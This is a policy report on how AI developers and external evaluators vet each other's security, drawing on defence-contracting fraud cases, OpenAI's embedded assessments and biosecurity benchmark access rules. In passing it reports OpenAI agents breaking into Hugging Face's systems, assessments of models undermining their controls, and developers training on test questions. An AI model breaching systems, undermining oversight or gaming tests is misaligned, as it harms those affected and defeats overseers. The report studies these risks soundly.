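These cases can't show how common false scores are, since nobody sues over an accurate one. They are better evidence of how false scores are detected. Arnold & Porter count 17 settlements since the Justice Department began its campaign against cybersecurity fraud in 2021, and insiders started 11 of those cases. The four whistleblower awards in the table's cases were each between 18 and 23 percent of the payment, and ILC's former director received $2.35 million. He alleged that ILC ignored his warnings and then fired him for raising them. ILC appears to have paid another $180,000 to resolve the retaliation claim.

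In the MORSE, Georgia Tech and ILC settlements, half of the payment was restitution, so each contractor paid twice what the government recovered as its loss. If a contractor's gain from a false score equalled that loss, paying double would deter it only if the chance of detection were above one half. The real threshold is probably lower, because the gain may be only the money saved on security, and getting caught also brings legal fees, bad publicity and a risk of exclusion from future contracts. But paying double is a weak deterrent if most false scores go undetected.

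The MORSE case could also lead other contractors to avoid checking their own security, because the best evidence against the company came from a consultant it had hired. The law discourages such avoidance by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A data controller can help by going easier on applicants that promptly correct an answer, as NIH does with researchers who report their own violations.

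An AI developer has much weaker tools against an evaluator, because the Act covers only claims on government money. The developer can sue for breach of contract, but a small evaluator couldn't cover the loss of a stolen model, and its employees can't expect a reward for reporting a false answer. The developer can at least name a person for them to contact and require the evaluator not to punish anyone who does.

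### The Defense Department's retreat from outside certification

The Defense Department had planned to rely less on scores that contractors give themselves. It introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to verify that contractors had the safeguards they promised. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026), self-assessments began on November 10, 2025, and a year later many contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information were to need a certificate from an outside assessor to win a contract.

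On July 13, 2026, the department suspended that second phase. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" for small businesses (quoted in Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*). The Small Business Administration estimates that compliance costs a small firm about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment, according to Troutman (2026). These estimates may describe different kinds of firms, but if they are roughly right, removing the assessor saves about a third of the cost. Most of the rest pays for safeguards that remain compulsory. One five-person company got a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and repairs, far below the official estimate but still nearly $40,000 per employee.

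The body that accredits the assessors objected. In *The Cyber AB's Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC*, Travis argues that self-assessment has already failed among defence contractors and that nothing can replace outside verification. The organisation depends on the programme, so its view is unsurprising, but *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that contractors were also questioning their self-assessed scores, even as those scores reached a record high. Contractors may have improved, but scores would also rise if companies were learning what to write.

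SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses during its review, and that over half supported the pause. Many came from companies that would have had to pay for certification, so the responses are little evidence about whether it improves security. Davies also criticised the programme for relying too much on assessments at a single point in time. Certificates do have this weakness, but so do self-assessments.

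The pause was still in force when small contractors testified to Congress on November 18. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that a September 3 memo requires contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessment and keep those for self-assessment. The department can still send its own assessors to selected companies. One witness said the department's task force had concluded that clearer marking of sensitive information would do most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. Contractors now often secure whole packages of documents because nobody has told them which pages are sensitive. An AI developer can avoid the same waste by specifying which files need the strictest protection.

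Some demand for certificates will probably survive without the mandate, because large contractors can require them from their own suppliers. In a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, covered in MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026), only 23.3 percent of the large contractors said they were relaxing the requirement, and 39.5 percent were undecided. Of all respondents, 78.2 percent were still working towards certification or already had it. Redspin sells these assessments, so its respondents may be unusually committed to certification.

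### The withdrawn software attestation and the case for signing

The White House, by contrast, dropped its attestation requirement for software. A 2022 memorandum from its Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had required federal agencies to get signed attestations from software producers that they followed certain secure development practices. A common form followed in 2024. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) reports that OMB withdrew the requirement on January 23, 2026, calling it "unproven and burdensome" and saying that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. OMB also complained that the policy did not address insecure hardware and kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs. Agencies may still use the form, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*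 (2026).

It is reasonable to call a form that producers filled in about themselves "unproven", but "burdensome" is harder to accept. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner writes on behalf of SAFECode, a software industry group that might have been expected to welcome the change, that it didn't find the attestation especially burdensome. A producer with a mature security programme only had to state that it followed the practices, and one attestation was valid for the whole government. If every agency now writes its own form, producers will spend more time on paperwork and less on secure software. SAFECode's main complaint about the old form was that it covered too few of the practices in NIST's framework. Producers without a mature programme may have found it much harder to sign truthfully.

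The best argument for attestation is that it costs little. A controller with thousands of applicants can't visit them all, but it can collect a signature from each, which is worthwhile even if it raises the chance of a true answer by only a few percentage points. Attestation also helps the controller direct its inspections, because if an applicant hesitates over one sentence, the controller knows to check what that sentence covers.

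A signature also makes someone answerable. MORSE's score of 104 in the government's database gave its employees and prosecutors a specific, dated claim to challenge, rather than a vaguer complaint about poor security. A signature works best when the statement names the systems it covers and the person who checked them. An official who signs a promise that "all systems" are secure may be able to say afterwards that nobody told him about the one that leaked.

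The evidence that attestations lead to repairs is weaker. TRUSTe claimed that every site it certified had to change something, but it was defending its own product. MORSE's scores from outside assessors rose from −142 to 57, 82 and then 110 in less than two years, but much of that happened during a lawsuit. The Defense Department doesn't seem to know how often attestations lead to repairs without a lawsuit. In a set of questions reproduced by the SBA Office of Advocacy, it asked contractors in 2026 whether self-assessments had made their security more dynamic or whether they did them only for compliance.

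## How AI developers vet external evaluators

AI developers have no common form for judging an evaluator's security, such as NIH's tick box or the Defense Department's score. Hurel and colleagues reported in May 2026 that developers still decided case by case, with inconsistent security expectations, and that no shared international standard existed for giving outsiders access to the most advanced models. How carefully a developer needs to check an evaluator depends first on what the evaluator asks for.

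### From prompts to weights

At a minimum, evaluators ask to send prompts to an unreleased model and read its replies. They often also want earlier checkpoints, or a "helpful-only" version that the developer hasn't trained to refuse dangerous requests. They ask for reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working on a problem, because these can show whether the model was unable to do a hacking task or refused to attempt it. Some want log-probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each possible next word is, to measure its abilities more precisely from fewer samples. The most ambitious want to retrain the model, examine its weights, or search the training data and the records of the developer's own tests.

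OpenAI gave METR access to the final GPT-5.6 Sol model, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning traces for its evaluation (METR, 2026). METR accessed all three through an API, a software interface to OpenAI's servers, so it did not need a copy of the model.

Charnock and colleagues sort requests for access by how deeply the evaluator can examine the model, how much the developer discloses about it, and how long the work lasts. They combine the first two criteria into three access levels and match each level to a phrase the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice uses for "appropriate" access.

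| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might suit | Phrase in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Prompts and outputs | Minimal, such as a list of safety measures | A minor update, or a new model with low risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Some internals, such as log-probabilities, and retraining on the evaluator's own data | Substantial, such as the share of training data that could serve harmful purposes | A significant jump in ability | "The state of the art" |
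| AL3 (white-box) | All internal activity, and retraining towards goals the evaluator defines | Comprehensive, such as controlled searches of the training data and full internal test reports | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results | "More innovative" |

These labels are useful shorthand but a poor basis for vetting. Charnock and colleagues list raw reasoning traces under black-box access (AL1), whereas Hurel and colleagues borrow the three levels but put the traces at AL2. A developer and an evaluator could therefore both agree to "AL1" and disagree about whether it includes the traces. No single level covers the five-person team in the cyberattack example, either. Its engineer wants to retrain checkpoints, which is grey-box access, but its analyst wants to search the training records, which counts as comprehensive information.

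The levels also don't show who holds the data. An evaluator that uses some white-box tools through an API, while the weights stay on the developer's servers, is a smaller theft risk than one that downloads a single checkpoint. Either evaluator may keep its own files, including transcripts of dangerous answers, the data it used for retraining, and prompts that defeat the model's safeguards. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers should still ask where the evaluator stores those files and when it deletes them.

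### The RUSI matrix

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) after three online workshops between October and December 2025. The workshops covered, in turn, how to think about the risks of outside evaluation, which risks come with which kinds of access, and how to reduce them. They consulted 39 experts, including engineers, evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and people from AI companies. Some of the experts commented on drafts between sessions, and the report went through peer review in early 2026.

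The result is a matrix that sets eight kinds of access against seven security risks and one outcome, the use of a model to cause harm. Here is part of it:

| Kind of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | Not rated | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
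| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. "Medium" means that the access helps an attacker but isn't the main route, and "low" means that it helps only indirectly. The ratings describe how useful the access would be to an attacker, not how likely an attack is. For example, the ability to send prompts rates high for jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safety training), but every customer can send prompts once a model is on sale.

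Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access overall, and that prompting and evaluation results are among the least risky. But they rate the risk of accidental exposure as high for evaluation results, which an evaluator produces itself and is most likely to keep on its own computers.

The ratings rest partly on expert judgement, and the evidence behind them is thin. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the real incidents in the report had nothing to do with outside evaluators. The closest case is the leak of Meta's LLaMA. Google supported the project, although the report states that its views are not necessarily Google's. AI companies may benefit from high ratings, which justify tighter restrictions, and evaluators may benefit from low ones. Both took part, which gives some protection against a one-sided result. A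 developer can use the matrix to decide what to ask about, but shouldn't refuse a request merely because a cell is marked "high".

Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to undergo a "security posture" assessment before they get access, but don't specify its questions or a pass mark. They also recommend developing a security standard for outside access, so the assessment would have to begin before anyone had agreed on what to measure. Their other recommendations suggest some of its content: multi-factor authentication, hardware security keys, security screening of staff, rules for storing and keeping transcripts, and a duty to report breaches.

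Under one list of controls, the developer alone is responsible for every technical control, including restricted APIs, environments that block exports, and credentials that expire automatically. Evaluators share responsibility for the contracts and most of the procedures. A posture assessment built on this division could be quite short, because a developer that issues the security keys and closes the accounts itself doesn't need to ask the evaluator about either. It can ask about staff and transcripts instead.

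### What the Code, the Forum and AEF-1 ask for

Companies can use the EU Code of Practice to meet the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. According to Hurel and colleagues, companies that sign it commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources. This access includes, where appropriate, a model's internal components and versions of the model without safety measures. Under the Code, evaluators should also have suitable information security and agree to protect confidential material.

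The Code is more definite about time. Charnock and colleagues report that it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, about four times what outside evaluators had for two Claude models in 2025. The time allowed affects security as well as the quality of the evaluation. If the whole evaluation lasts a week and a security questionnaire takes two weeks to complete and review, the developer has to start the questionnaire long before the model is ready or skip it.

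The Frontier Model Forum describes how its member companies arrange "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose" assessments where they consider them appropriate. Unlike NIST SP 800-171, this account of industry practice doesn't set requirements that an evaluator could meet. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear energy, which has international safety guidelines and national safety regulators. It recommends substantial but controlled access to model internals, with layers of defence against outside attackers and untrustworthy insiders.

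Without a standard, an evaluator's security duties come mostly from its contract with each developer, so an evaluator with four clients might have to meet four different sets of requirements. Charnock and colleagues list measures that companies could borrow from other industries, including non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms, and a ban on wireless connections for devices that don't belong to the company.

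AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the evaluator's side of the relationship by setting minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. For example, the evaluator must have enough technical access to assess the characteristics under test. To protect independence, the company under test must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must clearly disclose relevant conflicts of interest.

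### A checklist that honest answers can pass

AEF-1 comes with a checklist in which evaluators attest to their own independence, as they might attest to encryption in a security questionnaire. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that an evaluator can answer the checklist truthfully and still have serious conflicts of interest.

One checklist question is whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously" work for the company under test or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, just finished consulting for it, or holds a job offer from it can answer no. Bak-Coleman found that in METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR also evaluated OpenAI with help from a contributor who had previously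 left the company, and the earlier job did not appear on that report's checklist.

A yes-or-no question about multi-factor authentication has the same flaw. Academic journals avoid the problem with a look-back period. *PNAS*, for instance, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 could ask evaluators to list every job, consulting contract, job offer and discussion of a job with the company or its competitors in the past four years. American cardiology societies go further by barring members with a relevant tie from voting on the recommendations it affects, though those members can still join the discussion.

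Bak-Coleman's other objections are harder to fix with better wording. Evaluators who hope to be invited to test the next model have a reason to be lenient with the current one. Everyone who does this work for a living has that incentive, so they would all give the same answer to a question about it.

After Bak-Coleman's first post on the subject, in late November, people involved in the Forum contacted Bak-Coleman and pointed to AEF-1 as their independence guidelines. Bak-Coleman responded to that document in a second post on December 3. The standard is partly defensible, because its general condition on disclosing conflicts could reasonably cover a job offer even though no specific question mentions one. METR also appears to have published the fact that its checklist answer left out, since Bak-Coleman's link for the Anthropic example leads to the disclosures in METR's own report. But someone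 who reads only the checklist would miss it, and a less scrupulous evaluator could give the literal answer and disclose nothing more.

### The embedded assessments of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, developers began offering to let evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic promised to admit independent evaluators with the same access as an employee, and on September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Later that month, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish them.

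OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company is opening checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents, depending on what each assessor needs. The four arrangements differ a good deal:

| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI opens | A notable limit |
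|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and flagged behaviour | Conversations only with approved employees |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records for that run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
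| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw reasoning and selected tests | No publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the vetting. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. The team works at OpenAI's offices for six weeks from early December, on devices that OpenAI supplies. The company's published protocols also cover a secure on-site environment and cooling-off periods.

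The evaluators use OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI vets individual people rather than the organisation's systems. The drawback is that a company could refuse to approve a capable critic. Transluce can take disagreements about its conditions to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say whether these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and the committee receives the full version. Transluce also promises to publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI declined. This is a useful safeguard because refusing access publicly is harder for the company than refusing it privately.

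Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights. Six Apollo researchers will spend four months at OpenAI. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, OpenAI may withhold information from them because of technical infeasibility, security risks or the need to protect intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything merely because it would make the company look bad.

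METR had less freedom in its earlier work on GPT-5.6 Sol. It signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post about the results. METR disclosed this at the top of the post so readers could take it into account. A security team could check a draft for secrets, but it is less clear why a communications team would need to approve it.

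Goodfire has the most complicated position of the four. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, so OpenAI has admitted a company in which its main rival may still hold a stake. This raises a question about leaks for OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose such a stake but wouldn't forbid it. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information, which gives readers reason to question Goodfire's independence. Zvi Mowshowitz cites the report in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. A security questionnaire probably wouldn't uncover either Anthropic's stake or OpenAI's interest in buying the company.

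### When the developer attests to the evaluator

Evaluators also have to rely on what developers tell them, through the same kinds of attestations and questionnaires that data controllers use to vet applicants. For one of METR's earlier evaluations, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, according to Charnock and colleagues. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied updated answers to key claims from a questionnaire METR wrote.

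Attestations that developers give evaluators have the same weaknesses as those that evaluators give developers. A developer's statement that its results don't contradict the evaluator's could be true because the developer ran few tests, or because both missed the same ability. METR couldn't tell from the statement alone. Charnock and colleagues place yes-or-no attestations at the minimal end of their scale for sharing internal results. A more informative disclosure would include the developer's methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and the fullest would include complete reports and transcripts. Fuller disclosures also contain more that a thief could use, so the evaluator's own security limits how much evidence it can get beyond the developer's word.

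Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report this and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions to an Apollo researcher that her team switched off a monitoring system for two days during a training run. Apollo could check the monitoring records and, on its own authority, report any gap it found. If its agreed access didn't cover those records, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. OpenAI might confirm the engineer's account, correct it, or refuse. If OpenAI refused, readers would learn that it had declined to confirm something, but perhaps not what.

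There are good reasons for such a rule. The engineer may have misunderstood what happened, or may know only that her team switched the system to a backup. Employees may also speak more freely if their remarks won't be published. And a formal statement gives outsiders something definite to hold the company to, as MORSE's recorded score did. But the rule also lets OpenAI decide whether its employees' accounts become public whenever Apollo can't find other evidence, and OpenAI controls most of that evidence. The right to report a refusal is therefore essential, and it would be stronger if Apollo could also say what the question was about.

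The rule matters less if employees don't talk to the assessors. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told reporters that assessors can ask to speak to others. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Whether or not those firings were justified, other employees may now hesitate to tell an assessor anything awkward.

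### Security as a reason and as an excuse

Developers have reason to worry about leaks. US prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems, and a company has far more opportunity to vet its own employees than to vet an evaluator's staff. Even limited access can expose secrets, and Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. They also warn that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. But they think a leak by an evaluator is unlikely and that ordinary technical and legal safeguards can probably contain the risk.

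Critics of OpenAI's programme argue that the restrictions go well beyond this risk. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said that conversations with staff help outsiders find their blind spots. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that Nightingale's researchers think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Mowshowitz welcomes the four assessments but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

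Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each. The magazine isn't neutral, since its parent company is suing OpenAI. But the assessors don't dispute the central point, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied to critics that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

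A security objection is more convincing when it names a risk that no narrower safeguard would address. Keeping the weights on OpenAI's servers clearly meets this standard. The case for the ban on Slack is less clear. A company's entire message history contains personnel matters and commercial plans that an assessor has no need to read, and least privilege would exclude those but not the channels where engineers discuss the training run under assessment. An assessor could read these channels on a company device that blocks copying. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models has some basis in security, since Hurel and colleagues note that evaluation results can reveal a developer's progress to rivals. But it also keeps the public from learning about what may be the company's most capable models. Delaying publication, or publishing a summary without scores, might protect the same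 secrets.

Restrictions can also weaken an investigation by leaving too little time for it. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff and another researcher had six days on site in total, spread over three visits. They had so much material to read in that time that they relied heavily on AI agents, whose work one of them described as often wrong or missing key details. A company could approve every document an assessor requests and still learn little from the assessment if it allowed only a week to read them.

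Certificates and long questionnaires put small evaluators at a disadvantage. If the developer supplies the machines, a group of three doesn't need its own secure computing facility, which removes one of the largest costs of taking part. But embedding staff with the developer still takes people and money. Apollo is committing six people for four months, and Transluce is accepting only computing power, equipment and a place to work from OpenAI, not payment. A group without generous donors could hardly do the same, and payment from the developer would again raise the problem of independence. Working remotely through a restricted API is cheaper but usually gives a shallower view.

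### Proposals for shared accreditation

Developers could avoid much of this negotiation if they could rely on a single judgement about each evaluator. Hurel and colleagues propose that developers, evaluators and governments agree on common names for levels of access, standards for how developers grant, monitor and end it, and a way to share information about incidents. They also want evaluators who work across borders to face compatible rules. Their matrix would also improve if developers recorded which of its threats occurred.

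Governments have started developing common methods. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, offers guidance for outside evaluators. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU and Japan. Such guidance could become the basis for accreditation, but someone would still have to inspect evaluators to check that they follow it.

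An essay in Tech Policy Press uses Germany's TÜV organisations as a model for trusted outside assessors of AI. These independent inspection bodies grew out of efforts to stop steam boilers from exploding. The essay argues that AI should have such institutions before its first disaster, since its risks extend beyond isolated accidents. The comparison is more useful for testing models than for vetting evaluators, because a boiler inspector doesn't carry away anything a rival manufacturer could use. An AI version of the TÜV would therefore need strong security of its own.

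An accreditation scheme for evaluators could have tiers based on their level of access. Evaluators that only send prompts through an API might need individual accounts, multi-factor authentication and rules for storing transcripts. Those that work with a model's internals on the developer's servers might also need staff screening and checks for conflicts of interest. Only evaluators that hold weights or training data on their own machines would need a full site audit. The accrediting body would inspect each evaluator once, and developers would then ask only about the people and files involved in a particular project. A two-person group could qualify for the lowest tier at modest cost and still do useful work.

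Accreditation would also make weak security objections harder to defend. Currently, a developer can reject an evaluator over unspecified concerns, and the evaluator cannot show that they are unfounded. If an independent body had already approved the evaluator for the relevant tier, the developer would have to explain what more it wanted.

If developers run the accrediting body, they choose their own examiners, and OpenAI already says it wants to help establish best practices for embedded assessments. If evaluators run it, they approve each other, and Bak-Coleman's criticism of AEF-1 suggests they may overlook conflicts they all share. A public body would have fewer such ties but may struggle to hire people who understand both model evaluation and security. Any accrediting body would need to publish how many applicants it rejects and what happens to those it accepts. Without those figures,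 developers couldn't tell a demanding scheme from one like TRUSTe's, whose certified websites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

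## How holders of hazardous test data vet AI developers

When an AI developer wants to use an evaluator's test of dangerous biological knowledge, the developer becomes the applicant. The evaluator then has to guard against misuse of the material and against the developer spoiling the test by training a model on it.

### What applicants have to disclose

One of the simplest applications is for access to a collection of papers that accompanies the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Researchers use the papers to study how to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, known as unlearning. SecureBio, a Boston nonprofit that works on biological threats, takes requests for the biology papers (WMDP-Bio) through a Google form that also names the Center for AI Safety.

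SecureBio asks applicants for their name, email address and institutional affiliations, and for a list of everyone else who may have access to the papers. Academics also name their principal investigator. Everyone who applies agrees not to distribute the papers beyond the listed collaborators without explicit permission. The form's first page has no questions about purpose, storage, security or deletion. SecureBio tells applicants to write if the papers haven't arrived within 24 hours, which suggests that it does little checking.

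This may be reasonable for a collection of scientific papers, if most of them are already in libraries and the selection is the main thing to protect. SecureBio can also use the list of collaborators to work out whom to ask if the collection turns up elsewhere. But if every applicant gets an identical copy, SecureBio can't tell whose copy leaked.

SecureBio has been more careful with the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, many with photographs. SecureBio left out a small amount of virology material that it judged too hazardous, according to its paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* announced that the test was available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers working on AI and biology.

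In an FAQ for experts writing questions for what appears to be the same test, SecureBio reserved the right to publish only part of the test or set conditions on access. It promised the results to any organisation with "a track record of responsibly handling datasets like this" and said the questions would stay separate from AI developers. The Forum's "safety teams" presumably include those at AI companies, so either SecureBio relaxed this rule or the separation must now exist within each company, between the people who test models and the people who train them.

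The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3) has 1,010 prompts, based on an outline of the steps in a biological attack. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, worried that the outline could help an attacker, so they withheld details of four of its nine categories from the public version. They offered the full outline on request to people with an established record of AI safety work. The offer doesn't cover the prompts themselves, which the Frontier Model Forum described as forthcoming, pending a hazard review. A later paper in the series, by Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), reports a trial of the prompts but gives no terms for obtaining them.

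SecureBio's newest set, described in *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), has 542 prompts that test whether models refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones.

| Material | Who may have it | What the holder keeps back |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio papers | Applicants who complete the form and agree not to redistribute | Nothing stated |
| VCT | Safety teams, regulators and academics in the field, as announced | The most hazardous virology, which is not in the test |
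| B3 outline | People with a record of AI safety work | Details of four categories, from everyone else |
| B3 prompts | No published terms | Model answers, which the dataset doesn't include |
| BioTIER | Evaluators with a legitimate purpose; study data for organisations with a record of AI safety research | A private set of extra prompts |

None of these holders defines a track record. Checking for one takes little effort and probably works well for a safety team the holder already knows, but the holder learns nothing from it about the computer that will store the file. Requiring one may also exclude the developers that most need the test. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers and found that they refused between 5.6 percent (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of dangerous requests. A developer whose models refuse almost nothing may have little safety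 work to show. However, SecureBio tested all these models itself without first giving their developers the prompts.

### Running the test for the developer

SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes several of its later tests as non-public. For one pre-release assessment, SecureBio ran four question-and-answer tests on a developer's checkpoint, which got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). When SecureBio runs the tests itself, the developer can learn how capable its model is without receiving the questions and answers.

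Withholding a test from an AI developer doesn't completely hide it, because the questions still have to reach the model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer's logs may contain every question. SecureBio's practices, published in 2026 to expand on the evaluators' standard AEF-1, partly address this. SecureBio doesn't give companies the solutions or scoring information for its private tests, and it bans them from training on any part of its tests. It also keeps some tasks as holdout sets, which it doesn't share with any outside organisation, and adds canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that make copies easier to find.

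| Practice | Promise it backs up | Breach it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private holdout set | The company won't train on the test | A model does much better on shared questions than on private ones | Training on a few questions, or on the private ones if the company logged them |
| Canary strings | The company won't pass the test on | A copy appears on the public web | A private copy, or one without the string |
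| Withheld solutions | The company won't misuse the test or train on it | None; this limits the damage from a breach | Answers the company writes itself |
| Summary scores only | The company won't tune its model to particular questions | None; this makes tuning harder | A company that studies its own logs |

Whether a holdout set can reveal a breach depends partly on its size. Suppose a model gets a share *p₁* of *n₁* shared questions right and a share *p₂* of *n₂* private ones. If both sets are equally difficult, the typical size of a chance difference between the two scores is roughly

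*standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)*

If a model scores 80 percent on 300 shared questions and 60 percent on 100 private ones, the standard error of the difference is 5.4 percentage points. The 20-point gap is almost four times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Chance often produces a gap of 5 points, which is about one standard error. A holdout set of this size can therefore reveal that a company trained on the whole test, but probably not that it trained on a few dozen questions.

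Even a large gap doesn't show who caused it. The company may have trained on the test deliberately, an employee may have copied the file into the wrong folder, or another recipient may have posted the questions online. If the holder gave each recipient a different canary string, the string in a leaked copy could help identify whose copy it was.

The holdout questions also reach the developer's servers when SecureBio runs them there. SecureBio could retire each question after one use, which is expensive when specialists have to write them, or it could ask the developer to delete its logs and rely on another promise from the developer.

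### If the company breaks its contract

SecureBio says its procedures are "robust to harmful misuse even if firms violate the terms" of their contracts. This is plausible for the VCT. The test covers standard laboratory methods, AI developers don't get the solutions, and by 2025 SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of the virologists it was compared with. A company with such a model would gain little dangerous knowledge from the questions.

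The claim is harder to accept as applying to every test, because SecureBio also has questions about practical problems with biological agents that could be made into weapons, and these may be informative even without their answers. SecureBio doesn't explain which procedures would prevent misuse after a breach, or whether anyone outside has tested them. The claim also doesn't cover the risk that a company trains on the questions, which SecureBio may detect afterwards but can't undo.

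Ackerman and colleagues make a stronger claim for B3, arguing that models can't be trained on it because the correct answers aren't online. But a company could write its own answers or train the model to refuse those prompts. They also suggest further training on the 124 prompts that produced the most dangerous answers. This could make the model safer, but a better score on the same prompts would then be weak evidence that it also refuses other dangerous requests. SecureBio's rules would forbid this training. A holder that wants developers to train on its prompts should keep a separate set for measuring the result.

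Leaving out the answers also makes a test harder to score. In the B3 trial, 15 specialists had to rate 942 answers from a model because there was no answer key for automatic scoring. The answers they rated as accurate and complete could nearly serve as the missing key, so the results need at least as much protection as the prompts. Marshall and colleagues withheld the name of one dangerous topic because most of the models they tested answered every prompt about it.

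A holder that gives a developer the file should therefore ask different questions from those in an ordinary security questionnaire, such as which employees can open the file, whether any training run draws on the folder that contains it, how long the developer keeps the test logs, and who can read them. The holder could also ask the developer to search its training data for the canary string during a video call. SecureBio reserves the right to change or refuse an evaluation if the protections against harmful use are inadequate, but its published practices don't specify which protections it expects.

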